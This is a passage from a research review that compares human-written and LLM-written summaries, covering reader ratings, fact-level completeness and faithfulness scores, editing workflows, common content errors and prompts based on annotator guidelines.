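| Dataset | Human score, source only | Average of five models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| SciNews | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| DiverseSumm | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| VISTA | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EurLexSum | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

Under the source-only check, all five models beat the human texts on SciNews. Journalists who write about research often add background for their readers, which lowers their score under this check. When the team restored the web search, the human score on SciNews rose to about its level on the other datasets. Humans led on those datasets with or without the web search.

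The recovery on SciNews may be inflated because the human references there are published news reports. A web search for one of their claims might find the same report, or another article based on it, and count that as support. The abstracts in VISTA and the official summaries in EurLexSum are also public, and Liu and colleagues don't describe removing such pages from the evidence. This can't explain the human lead on four datasets in the source-only check, but it could inflate the scores that rely on the web. All four tools also used GPT-5.4 to split and check the claims, including claims from GPT-5.4's own summaries.

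According to the paper's abstract, human summaries are more reliable, particularly for claims that involve reasoning or synthesis. Readers can't confirm this from the published scores, which don't separate claims by type. The closest evidence is a small demonstration in which the five models each wrote an abstract of the paper. The team found eight errors, at least one per model. Claude, for example, wrote that the study used eight measures of language when it used seven.

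### Which design choices change the verdict

The table sets out the human text and the question in each comparison.

| Comparison | Human text | What raters did | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, original references | Highlights and opening sentences of news articles | Gave separate scores | Models |
| Zhang and colleagues, new summaries | Freelancers' 50-word summaries | Gave separate scores, chose between pairs | Neither |
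| Pu and colleagues | Mostly found references | Chose between pairs | Models |
| *GUMSum* | Summaries under strict guidelines | Chose favorites after studying the guidelines | Humans |
| *References Matter* | Summaries under the same guidelines | Gave separate scores, picked best and worst | Models, narrowly |
| Liu and colleagues | Existing references from five datasets | Gave separate scores, then ranked | Humans |

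**The origin of the reference** is the explanation with the most direct support, because Zhang and colleagues changed the human text and kept the model. But references taken from existing texts don't always lose. *SciNews* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) paired research papers with existing news reports, and *What Is That Talk About?* (2025), which introduced VISTA, also relied on existing material. Texts of this kind won in 2026. The important difference may be whether the writer meant the text to stand on its own. An abstract or an official summary of a law has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the full document, while highlights appear beside the article they describe.

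Some of the "human" references in the 2026 study were written with substantial help from language models. For *CNNSum*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2024) had commercial LLMs write a synopsis of each chapter. Annotators then selected the important events, corrected conflicts between synopses and rewrote the material in their own words. Readers who prefer these references are therefore choosing text that people and models produced together.

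The human references for DiverseSumm are more puzzling. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, released the dataset with questions and answers that GPT-3.5 generated and people checked, not with prose summaries. Liu and colleagues state that they took their human references from the original releases, but don't explain what their raters saw for this dataset. Together, CNNSum and DiverseSumm supplied 500 of the 1,820 sources in the human evaluation. The fresh human summaries also beat the models on both datasets, which suggests that the mixed origins of the references didn't create the human lead, although there were only 24 fresh summaries per dataset.

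Readers may prefer text that a human and an LLM both worked on. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research abstracts, 45% of participants preferred the version an LLM had edited, while 27% to 28% preferred each of the purely human and purely generated versions. But most of that preference came from one of the study's conditions.

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier raters, when asked for one overall choice, overlooked missing content if the writing was fluent. Their own results give this only limited support, because the human summaries' win rates of 66% to 90% come from an overall ranking. Their raters scored each quality first, which may have made them pay more attention to content, but *References Matter* also collected separate scores and found no clear human lead. The explanation remains unproven because none of these studies gave the same summaries to two groups of raters and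 asked only one group for separate scores.

Length probably contributed to the human win in GUMSum, where the human summaries were twice as long as GPT-3's. It can't explain the human win in the 2026 comparison, where the models wrote more than the humans and still scored lower on informativeness.

Longer sources seem to favor human writers. Liu and colleagues divided the SciNews papers into three equal groups by length and compared the model judges' scores. The human lead on informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest, and the lead on faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57. The models were slightly ahead on coherence for the shortest papers but behind for the longest. This fits the tie on ordinary news articles. But longer papers may also differ in subject or difficulty, and nobody has tested shortened versions of the same texts. The type of text matters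 too, since the result was the opposite in a benchmark of conversation summaries.

In SciNews, changing the rule on how raters should treat outside facts reversed the result for the same summaries. The rule matters most where writers add background. GUMSum's raters counted outside information as a fault even if they knew it to be true, but this made little difference because the guidelines had already told the writers to leave such information out.

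Improvements in models can't alone explain the differences between these studies, because the most capable models lost clearly to human writers. The studies of those models also used the longest texts and the most carefully selected raters, so the losses don't show that newer models would still only tie with freelancers on short news. Zhang and colleagues released the freelance summaries, so researchers could now run that comparison.

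## What fact-level checks find, in conversations and in specialist texts

Reader ratings show which summary people prefer, but not which facts it omits or gets wrong. A fact-level check breaks the source and the summary into small statements and counts the matches. Human references have done even worse in fact-level checks of conversation summaries than in studies of website highlights.

### Three scores from two lists

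The check needs two lists. One contains the source's key facts, meaning the statements that a good summary should include. The other contains every claim in the summary. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, use them to calculate three scores:

completeness = key facts that the summary contains ÷ all key facts

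conciseness = summary sentences that contain a key fact ÷ all summary sentences

faithfulness = summary claims that the source supports ÷ all summary claims

Suppose a customer calls a shop, and the conversation has five key facts:

1. Ana's lamp arrived broken.
2. Ana wants a new lamp, not a refund.
3. The shop will send a new lamp on Friday.
4. Ana must send the broken lamp back.
5. The shop will pay the return postage.

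One summary reads, "Ana's lamp arrived broken. She wants a new one, not a refund. The agent apologized. The shop will send a new lamp on Friday by express delivery." It contains the first three key facts, so its completeness is 3/5, or 60%. Three of its four sentences contain a key fact, so its conciseness is 75%. It makes seven claims: the lamp arrived broken, Ana wants a new one, she doesn't want a refund, the agent apologized, the shop will send a lamp, it will do so on Friday, and it will use express delivery. If nobody on the call mentioned express delivery, its faithfulness is 6/7, or 86%.

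Another summary reads, "Ana's lamp arrived broken, so the shop will send a new one on Friday." It scores 100% on conciseness and faithfulness but only 40% on completeness. If the task was to write one short sentence, this may be about the best possible summary.

The scores are crude. Conciseness doesn't account for sentence length, so a 60-word sentence with one key fact counts the same as a 10-word one. Faithfulness gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong delivery method lowers the score as much as a wrong outcome.

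### Human references for 1,800 conversations

Zhou and colleagues built OmniCSEval, a benchmark drawn from 13 existing datasets of English conversations. It has 300 conversations from each of six settings: everyday chats, media interviews, film and television scripts, customer service, healthcare and meetings. The team had 28 models summarize every conversation, then scored the models' summaries and the datasets' own human references in the same way. The table compares the human references with summaries by OpenAI's GPT-5, which had the highest completeness, and GPT-4.1 nano, one of the weakest models in the study.

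| Summaries | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 39.1% | 65.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.6% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.7% | 80.5% | 96.4% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop treating the references in many conversation datasets as an upper limit on quality. They add that ROUGE and BERTScore may give a model a lower score for including facts that a sparse reference lacks.

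The averages hide large differences between settings. In healthcare, the human references contained 81.8% of the key facts, more than the summaries of 25 of the 28 models. In meetings, they contained 15.1%. Much of this variation follows the length of the references:

| Setting | Length of key-fact list (tokens) | Length of human reference (tokens) | Human completeness | GPT-5 completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
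| Healthcare | 253 | 333 | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Scripts | 319 | 415 | 49.1% | 75.1% |
| Everyday chats | 103 | 38 | 38.7% | 81.8% |
| Customer service | 135 | 56 | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| Media interviews | 265 | 47 | 17.7% | 70.1% |
| Meetings | 393 | 113 | 15.1% | 80.7% |

In four of the six settings, the average reference is less than half as long as the list of facts it should contain. Nobody could fit 265 tokens of facts about an interview into 47 tokens. The models' prompt only told them to summarize the conversation and set no length limit. Their summaries averaged about 22 claims, while the average conversation had 15 key facts. The low completeness scores therefore mostly reflect that people wrote these references to be short, and aren't evidence that the writers missed what mattered.

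Length doesn't fully explain the human references' low scores. The references for scripts were longer than the key-fact lists but still contained only half the facts, although 19 of the 28 models included even fewer. Conciseness and faithfulness are measured as proportions of a summary's content, so a short summary has no obvious disadvantage on either. Even in healthcare, the human references scored below all 28 models on both.

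### Who chose the key facts

Conciseness depends on the list of key facts, since a sentence about anything else counts as padding. Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated the facts for each conversation and then reviewed its own list. Zhou and colleagues automatically accepted the 25,972 facts that it kept. Four authors reconsidered the 4,759 that it rejected and restored 1,659. No person reviewed the other 94% of the final list, and the reviewers could not add facts that Gemini had not proposed.

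Some of the key facts are odd choices. In the published example of a meeting about designing a remote control, four of the 19 key facts record which animal each team member drew. In a radio interview about a hurricane, one key fact is that the reporter's type of plane has four engines. A person who left out these details would score lower on completeness, even though their summary might well be better.

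A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the summaries into claims and did all the matching. Zhou and colleagues compared its decisions with those of graduate students on 120 summaries. Its decisions closely matched theirs on whether a summary contained a key fact (an F1 score of 0.96, averaged over matches and non-matches). They matched less well on whether the source supported a claim (a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5). All 120 summaries came from language models, so the test doesn't show how well DeepSeek handles human references, which are often terser. The students could also consult other LLMs about hard cases, which may have raised the agreement.

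The faithfulness score of 81.6% means that DeepSeek found no support for nearly one in five claims in the human references. Some of those claims are probably mistakes, but others may be true facts from outside the conversation. For one of the healthcare datasets, health professionals wrote the dialogues from real clinical notes, so a note could easily contain details missing from the dialogue.

In the 2026 reader study by Liu and colleagues, human summaries clearly won on content. This seems to contradict OmniCSEval, but the study's human texts were mostly longer and meant to stand on their own, and its sources were mainly documents rather than conversations. A fair test would give people and models the same sources, instructions and length limit. It would also have people help choose the key facts before seeing any summaries, apply the same rule on outside facts to both groups, and test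 the checker on human writing too. OmniCSEval keeps only the sources the same. Liu and colleagues came closer with their newly written human summaries, which still led on content.

OmniCSEval is better evidence of how models differ, because it gave them all the same prompt. Completeness ranged from 42% to 82%, so the choice of model matters a great deal for silver summaries of conversations. Models that reason before answering included more key facts but were often slightly less faithful. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 71.7% for completeness and 95.7% for faithfulness, compared with 60.1% and 96.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first. Most models were least faithful in everyday chats, even though these were the shortest conversations. When the team repeated the scoring with two other LLMs as checkers, the models' rankings stayed much the same.

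### Phone calls and repeated editing

Editing by other people can improve human summaries that leave out too much. Chaparala, Thebaud and colleagues (2026) tested this at Johns Hopkins University in *Beyond Transcripts*, using 13 telephone conversations of about five minutes each. They trained 18 native English speakers to write summaries from either the recording or a transcript.

The team compared ten workflows. Two had no editing. In others, the writer revised the summary after getting the other version of the conversation, or a second person revised it using one or both versions. In the two longest workflows, four editors revised the summary one after another, using only the version the original writer had used.

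To measure informativeness, the team pooled the summaries of a conversation and had an LLM list up to 30 key facts from them. The LLM then counted how many of these facts each summary supported. The table shows the resulting informativeness score, from 0 to 1, and the reported ratio of summary length to transcript length.

| Summary | Informativeness | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| From audio, unedited | 0.19 | 0.27 |
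| From audio, writer revised it with the transcript | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| From audio, one peer edit with the audio | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| From audio, four peer edits with the audio | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| From transcript, unedited | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| From transcript, four peer edits with the transcript | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, from audio | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.59 |

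Most of the improvement came from the first editor, who raised the score of the audio summaries from 0.19 to 0.41. Later changes were not statistically significant. When editors had both the recording and the transcript, the score reached only 0.26. Chaparala and colleagues suggest that having two versions may have overwhelmed the editors.

They conclude that repeated editing made the human summaries as informative as the LLMs', because the remaining differences weren't statistically significant. But a test on 13 conversations can easily miss a real difference, and Gemini's lead of 0.16 is large on this scale. It is safer to conclude that one round of editing removed most of the gap between the unedited audio summaries and GPT-4o's.

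Editing also made the summaries much longer, which helps on a measure that counts facts. Their final length is unclear because the reported figures conflict. The reported length ratio for the final audio summaries is 0.87, which would make them nearly as long as the transcripts and much longer than GPT-4o's summaries. But the team's figures for information per word imply about 210 words, which is a fifth of the average transcript and about the same length as GPT-4o's summaries.

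A more basic weakness of the scoring method is that the key facts come from the summaries rather than the conversation. No summary loses a point for an important fact that they all miss, and a summary gains a point for an invented fact if the LLM puts it on the list. The score therefore measures how much a summary includes relative to the others, not whether it is true.

The team also had GPT-4o rate how consistent each summary was with the transcript, and summaries that began from audio scored lower. They attribute this to listeners including things they heard that the transcript doesn't record. If so, these summaries lost points for including the information people were asked to listen for. The team did not measure whether a summary captured a speaker's tone.

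### Four content errors in legal and scientific summaries

Studies of specialist texts describe four recurring problems with content:

- **Omission:** the summary leaves out something that its readers need.
- **Invention:** it makes a claim that the source doesn't support.
- **Overgeneralization:** it states a finding more broadly than the source does.
- **Copying:** it repeats the source's wording where the writer should have rephrased or combined the material.

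People and models make all four, but not equally often.

### Omission

Summaries of United States Supreme Court opinions are a demanding test because the human reference is so authoritative. A Court attorney writes an official summary, called a syllabus, and the justices approve it. *CASESUMM* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) collected 25,600 opinions with their syllabuses. For 33 of the cases, law students read the opinion and ranked five unlabeled summaries: the syllabus, one from the legal database Westlaw, one from the public website Oyez, one by GPT-4 Turbo, and one by Mistral 7B, a small open model that the researchers had trained on syllabuses.

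The students most often preferred GPT-4's summaries. They ranked the syllabuses equal to or below the models' summaries on including relevant material, leaving out irrelevant material, clarity and legal style. So readers can find even a specialist's official summary less complete than a model's. The result rests on only 57 readings, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about half a rank. Students may also value different things from practicing lawyers.

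ROUGE-1 scores against the syllabuses rank a different model first. The trained Mistral model scored 48.1, against 45.1 for GPT-4, because it had learned to imitate the style of the syllabuses.

Human and LLM summaries of research papers showed no clear difference in omissions. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) compared annotations of the same 15 publications by a professor, a recent master's graduate and three versions of ChatGPT. Each annotation was a paragraph of roughly 100 words that summarized a paper and commented on it. The professor averaged 13.7 minutes per annotation and the graduate 21.1, close to the 15 minutes assumed earlier for the cost of a human summary.

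Two epidemiologists scored how well each annotation captured the paper's main points, from 1 to 7. One gave a score of 6 or 7 to 67% of ChatGPT's annotations and 60% of the human ones. The other gave those scores to 42% of ChatGPT's annotations and 47% of the human ones.

### Invention

The same two assessors also checked whether each claim appeared in the paper, and the human annotators did better than ChatGPT. The more lenient assessor found no errors in 83% of the human annotations and 64% of ChatGPT's. For the stricter assessor, the figures were 73% and 36%. The stricter assessor also found multiple errors in 44% of ChatGPT's annotations, compared with 7% of the human ones.

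In the worst case, the newest model, ChatGPT-5, produced an annotation about human papillomavirus for a paper on disorders of the jaw joint. The team had kept all the papers in one chat session, so earlier material may have interfered. Using a separate session for each paper would be a sensible precaution.

ChatGPT also commented much more often on a study's quality and its place in the literature. Both kinds of comment appeared in 73% to 80% of its annotations and 10% to 27% of the human ones, depending on the assessor. But the assessors gave credit for these comments even if they were wrong. In six of its 15 annotations, ChatGPT-5 warned of "selection bias" where the correct term was publication bias. Some of the extra errors may come from making more of these comments.

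The study is small, and the assessment was only partly blind. The stricter assessor correctly guessed the source of 71 of the 75 annotations, and the more lenient one had prompted ChatGPT-5. An earlier version of the paper by Colder Carras and colleagues reported no difference in errors. The published version added ChatGPT-5 and a new analysis, and found fewer errors in the human annotations. For the lenient assessor, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The discussion section still describes human and model annotations as "comparable" on errors, which doesn't fit the paper's results.

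In the Supreme Court study, the students found at least one factual error in about 20% of the trained Mistral model's summaries, while GPT-4 did about as well as the syllabuses. Mistral's errors included wrong citations and wrong lower-court outcomes, which a reader can check quickly. GPT-4's errors were subtler. One summary said that the Court had rejected a lower court's reasoning, when the Court had reversed the decision because of a separate constitutional issue. Someone checking only names, dates and outcomes would miss that mistake.

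### Overgeneralization

A summary can get every name and number right and still overstate a study's findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for three kinds of overstatement. A summary may turn a result about particular participants into a statement about a whole group, put a past-tense result in the present tense, or turn a description into a recommendation.

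One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarized it as "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. One part of the study used 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad claim of this kind. The table shows how many summaries contained such a claim with a simple request for a summary and with a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

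| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in three of these four models. Across the whole study, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, worked better. The odds were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7.

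Expert human writers mostly avoided the problem. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by several models with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarize research for other specialists. The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad claim. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. The ratio of frequencies is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 35% of the human summaries contained a broad claim, for example, about 72% of the models' summaries would, or roughly twice as many.

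The definition is also strict. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as overgeneralizing, although many readers would hardly notice. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether claims went beyond the source, not whether the broader claims were justified. That is a reasonable standard for a reference summary, which is supposed to represent one text. But the newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

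An ordinary faithfulness check could easily miss such claims. OmniCSEval instructs its checker to count a claim as supported if it "can be inferred" from the source. A lenient checker might decide that a drug's success in one trial supports the claim that the drug is effective.

### Copying the source's wording

Researchers who write review articles sometimes add a sentence under an important reference to explain what that paper contributed. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 of these notes, mostly from biology and medicine, and paired each with the abstract of the paper it described. They then had five open models summarize each abstract, giving them five examples and the length of the human note as a guide.

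On average, 46% of the different words in a human note were missing from the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models' summaries. The models' summaries were also harder to read than the human notes and the abstracts, according to seven standard formulas based on features such as sentence and word length. Lyu and Ke suggest that the models kept too much technical vocabulary.

The researchers had probably read the whole paper, in which case this comparison exaggerates the difference in skill. A word that isn't in the abstract may come from a later page. The notes can also contain the reviewer's opinion, which a model working from the abstract couldn't reproduce.

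Four of the five models wrote far more than the guide length. The human notes averaged 25 words. Gemma 3 came close with 29, but Llama 4 averaged 43, DeepSeek-R1 60, gpt-oss 62 and Qwen3 153. Qwen3's average was high partly because it sometimes repeated itself at length. Rarely, a model copied from the examples in its prompt instead of the abstract. In at least one summary by DeepSeek-R1, every three-word sequence also appeared in the examples. Anyone who puts an example in a prompt for silver summaries should search the output for phrases from it.

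Many papers in the collection have notes by several researchers, so Lyu and Ke could measure how much two people's notes on the same paper overlap. The average ROUGE-1 score between two people was only 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma 3 scored 0.26 against the human notes, almost as high as a second expert. The ROUGE scores for GUM-SAGE had no such human comparison.

Copying the source's words can be appropriate. In the Supreme Court study, the official syllabuses had a smaller share of words that weren't in the opinion than any model's summaries did. Lawyers have good reason to keep a court's exact words, and the GUMSum guidelines also favor the source's wording. The trained Mistral model had the largest share of new words, at 41.7%, and also made the most factual errors. Heddaya and colleagues suggest that the two may be related.

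## What happens when models are given the annotators' guidelines

In several of these comparisons, including GUM-SAGE, the human writers had detailed guidelines while the models had only a short prompt. One remedy is to put the guidelines in the prompt, which Zhou, Ringeval and Portet (2023, revised October 2025) tried with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in *Can GPT Models Follow Human Summarization Guidelines?* With the full guidelines, GPT-4 wrote summaries four to five times as long as the human references. A second prompt fixed the length, but the summaries still didn't look much like the references.

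### Four prompts for two kinds of conversation

The experiment used two datasets with known guidelines. DialogSum contains everyday English conversations. Its test set has 500 conversations, each with three human references. DECODA contains French phone calls to the Paris public transport operator, and its test set has 100 calls with 212 references.

The team compared four prompts:

- **Word limit:** write a summary of no more than 20 words for DialogSum or 25 for DECODA, which are the average lengths of the references.
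- **Guidelines:** follow the full text of the annotators' guidelines.
- **Guidelines with a role:** follow the same text, which now begins by telling the model that it is an annotator.
- **Guidelines, then shortening:** write a summary from the guidelines, then shorten that summary with the word-limit prompt.

Under the DialogSum guidelines, writers should keep the most important information, stay within 20% of the conversation's length, preserve names, and write formally from an observer's viewpoint. They should also keep tenses consistent and include causal links, important emotions and the speakers' intentions. Speakers whose names are unknown get a tag such as "Person1". Under the DECODA guidelines, a synopsis should give both the customer's and the agent's side and report the main reason for the call, any secondary issues, and whether the call solved the problem.

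### Longer summaries and lower ROUGE scores

The table shows GPT-4's results. The human scores come from comparing DialogSum's three references with one another. The last row shows the scores of a smaller model that the team trained on each dataset's references. The team computed BERTScore with a different language model for each dataset, so its two columns are not comparable.

| Summaries | DialogSum: words | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | DECODA: words | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
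|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 21 | 53.4 | 92.6 | 25 | – | – |
| Word limit | 19 | 34.9 | 89.2 | 24 | 35.2 | 73.2 |
| Guidelines with a role | 87 | 26.3 | 88.4 | 137 | 20.7 | 69.0 |
| Guidelines, then shortening | 20 | 35.4 | 90.3 | 26 | 32.1 | 72.3 |
| Trained model | 27 | 47.4 | 91.4 | 19 | 35.4 | 74.9 |

Much of the drop under the full guidelines is simple arithmetic. The formula for ROUGE-1 can be rewritten as

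ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reference + words in the summary)

An 87-word summary that contained every word of a 21-word reference would score 42 ÷ 108, or 39 on the 100-point scale, so no summary of that length could reach the human figure of 53. For a 137-word summary and a 25-word reference, the maximum is 31.

Shortening the summaries removes this ceiling, but the scores only returned to about the level reached with the plain word limit. On DialogSum, the best result for any GPT model and prompt was 35.8, nearly 18 points below the agreement between human writers. Using the guidelines and then shortening brought GPT-4's summaries slightly closer to the DialogSum references in meaning, as measured by BERTScore, but ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in phrasing, fell from 12.4 with the plain word limit to 9.6. On DECODA, the same two steps lowered both ROUGE-1 and BERTScore.

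Zhou, Ringeval and Portet point out that some of GPT-4's average scores are within one standard deviation of the average score between human references. This is a very weak test. For ROUGE-2, the human average is 26.7 and the standard deviation is 20.6, so any score above about 6 passes, including the 8.0 for the 87-word summaries.

### Why the summaries were so long

In DialogSum, the models exceeded the guidelines' explicit limit of 20% of the conversation's length. In one 47-word test conversation, a guest thanks a host for a pleasant weekend and the host invites the guest to come again. The limit allows about 9 words, and the three human references have 9 to 12. With the guidelines, GPT-3.5 wrote 64 words, more than the conversation itself. GPT-4 wrote 45 with the guidelines and the role, and 11 after shortening.

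The DECODA prompt, however, set no length limit, so a 137-word summary broke none of its rules, even though the human-written references averaged 25 words.

Telling the model that it was an annotator made no consistent difference. Only GPT-3.5 received the guidelines both with and without this statement. Adding it shortened the model's DialogSum summaries from 105 words to 89, but lengthened its DECODA summaries from 163 to 191.

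A fixed number of words worked much better than a percentage, perhaps because models don't have to estimate the length of the conversation first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o stayed within both limits on average, but GPT-3.5 wrote 29 words instead of 20 and 38 instead of 25. In *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, Retkowski and Waibel (2025) likewise found that LLaMA 3's ability to keep to a length depended heavily on the unit of measurement. They got it closer to the target by adjusting the requested length, generating several summaries and filtering them, and having the model revise its own text. These methods required no retraining, and summary quality stayed the same or improved.

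### Ratings against the guidelines

ROUGE doesn't measure whether a summary follows the guidelines, so the team turned DECODA's guidelines into rating criteria and added faithfulness as another. Three graduate students, all native French speakers, rated six summaries of each of 20 calls on a scale of 1 to 5. The calls were the ten shortest and the ten longest in the test set.

| Summaries | Words | Faithfulness | Main issues | Resolution | Overall |
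|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 25 | 3.72 | 4.15 | 3.25 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3.5, word limit | 44 | 4.02 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 4.10 |
| GPT-3.5, guidelines, then shortening | 38 | 3.97 | 4.47 | 4.20 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4, word limit | 23 | 4.13 | 4.37 | 2.70 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4, guidelines, then shortening | 25 | 3.93 | 4.30 | 4.05 | 4.03 |
| Trained model | 18 | 2.17 | 2.32 | 2.22 | 2.17 |

The two GPT-4 rows are the most useful comparison because their summaries are almost equally long. The guidelines raised the score for resolution from 2.70 to 4.05 and changed little else. The whole gain came from the longest calls, where the score rose from 1.23 to 3.90. On the shortest calls, it was 4.17 without the guidelines and 4.20 with them. When GPT-4 had only 25 words for a long call, it described the customer's problem and left out the outcome unless it was given the guidelines, which required it.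 GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on resolution, probably because its summaries ran over the limit and had room for the outcome anyway.

The students also agreed with one another most on resolution. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.46 to 0.55 for each pair of raters, compared with 0.27 to 0.42 for faithfulness. Their scores for secondary issues are close to meaningless, because one student found such issues in five calls, another in three and the third in one. These scores are left out of the table but count toward the overall score.

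GPT-4's shortened summaries beat the human references overall at the same length, so length doesn't explain their lead. Zhou, Ringeval and Portet suggest that the students preferred natural sentences to the references' clipped style. The students didn't rate the full-length summaries, so we don't know whether shortening lost anything they would have valued.

The team also had DeepSeek-R1 score summaries of 20 DECODA calls on the same four criteria. Like the students, it rated GPT-4 higher on reporting the resolution when GPT-4 had the guidelines (3.50, up from 2.45), and it rated the trained model by far the worst. It ranked the other summaries differently, putting GPT-4's shortened summaries first, with 3.98, and the human references third, with 3.75, ahead of the GPT-3.5 summaries that the students liked best. The judge and the students ordered 11 of the 15 pairs of summary types the same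 way, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.47. With 20 calls and individual scores that varied by a point or more, differences of 0.2 among the leaders could easily be chance. The team also instructed the judge to deduct faithfulness points for omissions, so that score partly measures completeness.

### Following the guidelines without resembling the reference

On DECODA, the trained model had the highest ROUGE-1 score but the lowest human ratings. Its summaries resembled the references but often misstated what happened in the calls. GPT-4's summaries were more accurate but less like the references.

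Zhou, Ringeval and Portet found them by looking for summaries with a low ROUGE-L but a high BERTScore, which suggests that they were close to the reference in meaning but not in wording. For one call, the reference reads, in translation, "Request for information about a large account order. Transferred to the relevant service." GPT-4, with the word limit, wrote that a seminar organizer wanted transport cards for international guests. The two texts share no words in French, so ROUGE-L is zero.

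The DECODA annotators mostly wrote notes about the request, while GPT-4 wrote sentences about the person calling. The guidelines in the prompt include no instruction to write clipped notes, so GPT-4 could follow all of them and still miss the style. A few example summaries might convey that style, but the experiment didn't include a prompt with both guidelines and examples.

Some references don't follow the guidelines either. In another call, a customer asks for train times from Meaux to Paris and gets them. Both human references include the request, but neither mentions that the agent answered it, although annotators were asked to include the resolution. GPT-4's shortened summary does include it, so it follows the guidelines more closely than the references do, but the extra words lower its ROUGE score.

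Real failures to follow the guidelines also lower the scores. When given only a word limit, GPT-4 referred to DialogSum's tagged speakers as "two friends" or "employees". It kept names and tags more often when it had gone through the guidelines first, but it still tended to describe what one speaker wanted and ignore the other. Some shortened DECODA summaries left out the resolution, and the summary of the seminar call again omitted the transfer to another department. The team chose these examples for their extreme scores, so they show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often.

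Even if LLMs followed the guidelines perfectly, their summaries wouldn't reproduce the range of human references. *References Matter* found that summaries by different people varied far more than summaries by different LLMs, especially in meaning and grammar.

### When more instructions make things worse

Small models may not handle a long list of rules well. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* tested five small models on 500 recent BBC articles with three prompts. One asked for a two-sentence summary, another also told the model that it was a helpful assistant, and the most detailed added four rules, such as capturing the main points and avoiding unnecessary details. The table compares the simplest and most detailed prompts. "Consistent" is the share of summaries that an automatic checker found to agree with the article.

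| Model | BERTScore, simple | BERTScore, detailed | Consistent, simple | Consistent, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 68.6 | 62.5 | 89.6% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.6 | 67.5 | 94.0% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 72.0 | 72.3 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.0 | 75.1 | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 73.7 | 73.8 | 97.6% | 97.2% |

The smallest model did much worse with the extra rules. Its summaries also grew from 65 words to 151, although every prompt asked for two sentences. The two largest models barely changed. The paper recommends simple prompts for small models, which is sensible advice for generating silver summaries on a laptop. But the four rules were so general that a good model would probably follow them anyway. Real annotation guidelines contain information a model can't guess, such as DECODA's requirement to report the resolution. The experiment doesn't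 show whether such guidelines would help a small model.

With larger models, a specific request can expose weaknesses that a general one doesn't. In *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called InstruSum by writing 100 requests for particular kinds of summary and pairing each with a long BBC article. One request asked for Democrats' and Republicans' views on information from the World Health Organization, and another for a gold mine's history in bullet points. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest.

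GPT-4 was the best of the four models, but 14% of its summaries contained a factual error. The rate was 36% for a version of GPT-3, which had made almost no errors on ordinary news summaries in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The requests may not be the only cause of this increase, because the team had deliberately chosen complicated articles.

One of GPT-4's errors shows how a request for a format can lead to a false statement. A timeline needs dates, and when GPT-4 was asked for a timeline about the carmaker Ford, it dated a piece of news to September 2021, although the article said only "in September".

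The team also edited model drafts by hand, making only the changes they thought necessary. Annotators ranked the edited summaries slightly ahead of GPT-4's at leaving out irrelevant material, slightly behind on overall quality, and equal on factual accuracy. Many of the drafts came from weaker models than GPT-4, so this isn't a direct test of editing.

Checking whether a summary meets such a request is hard to automate. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues tried 40 combinations of LLM judge and scoring method. On overall quality, the best of them ranked the five sets of summaries exactly as the human annotators did. For summaries of a single article, however, the highest correlation with the annotators was only 0.48.

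### Rewriting guidelines for models

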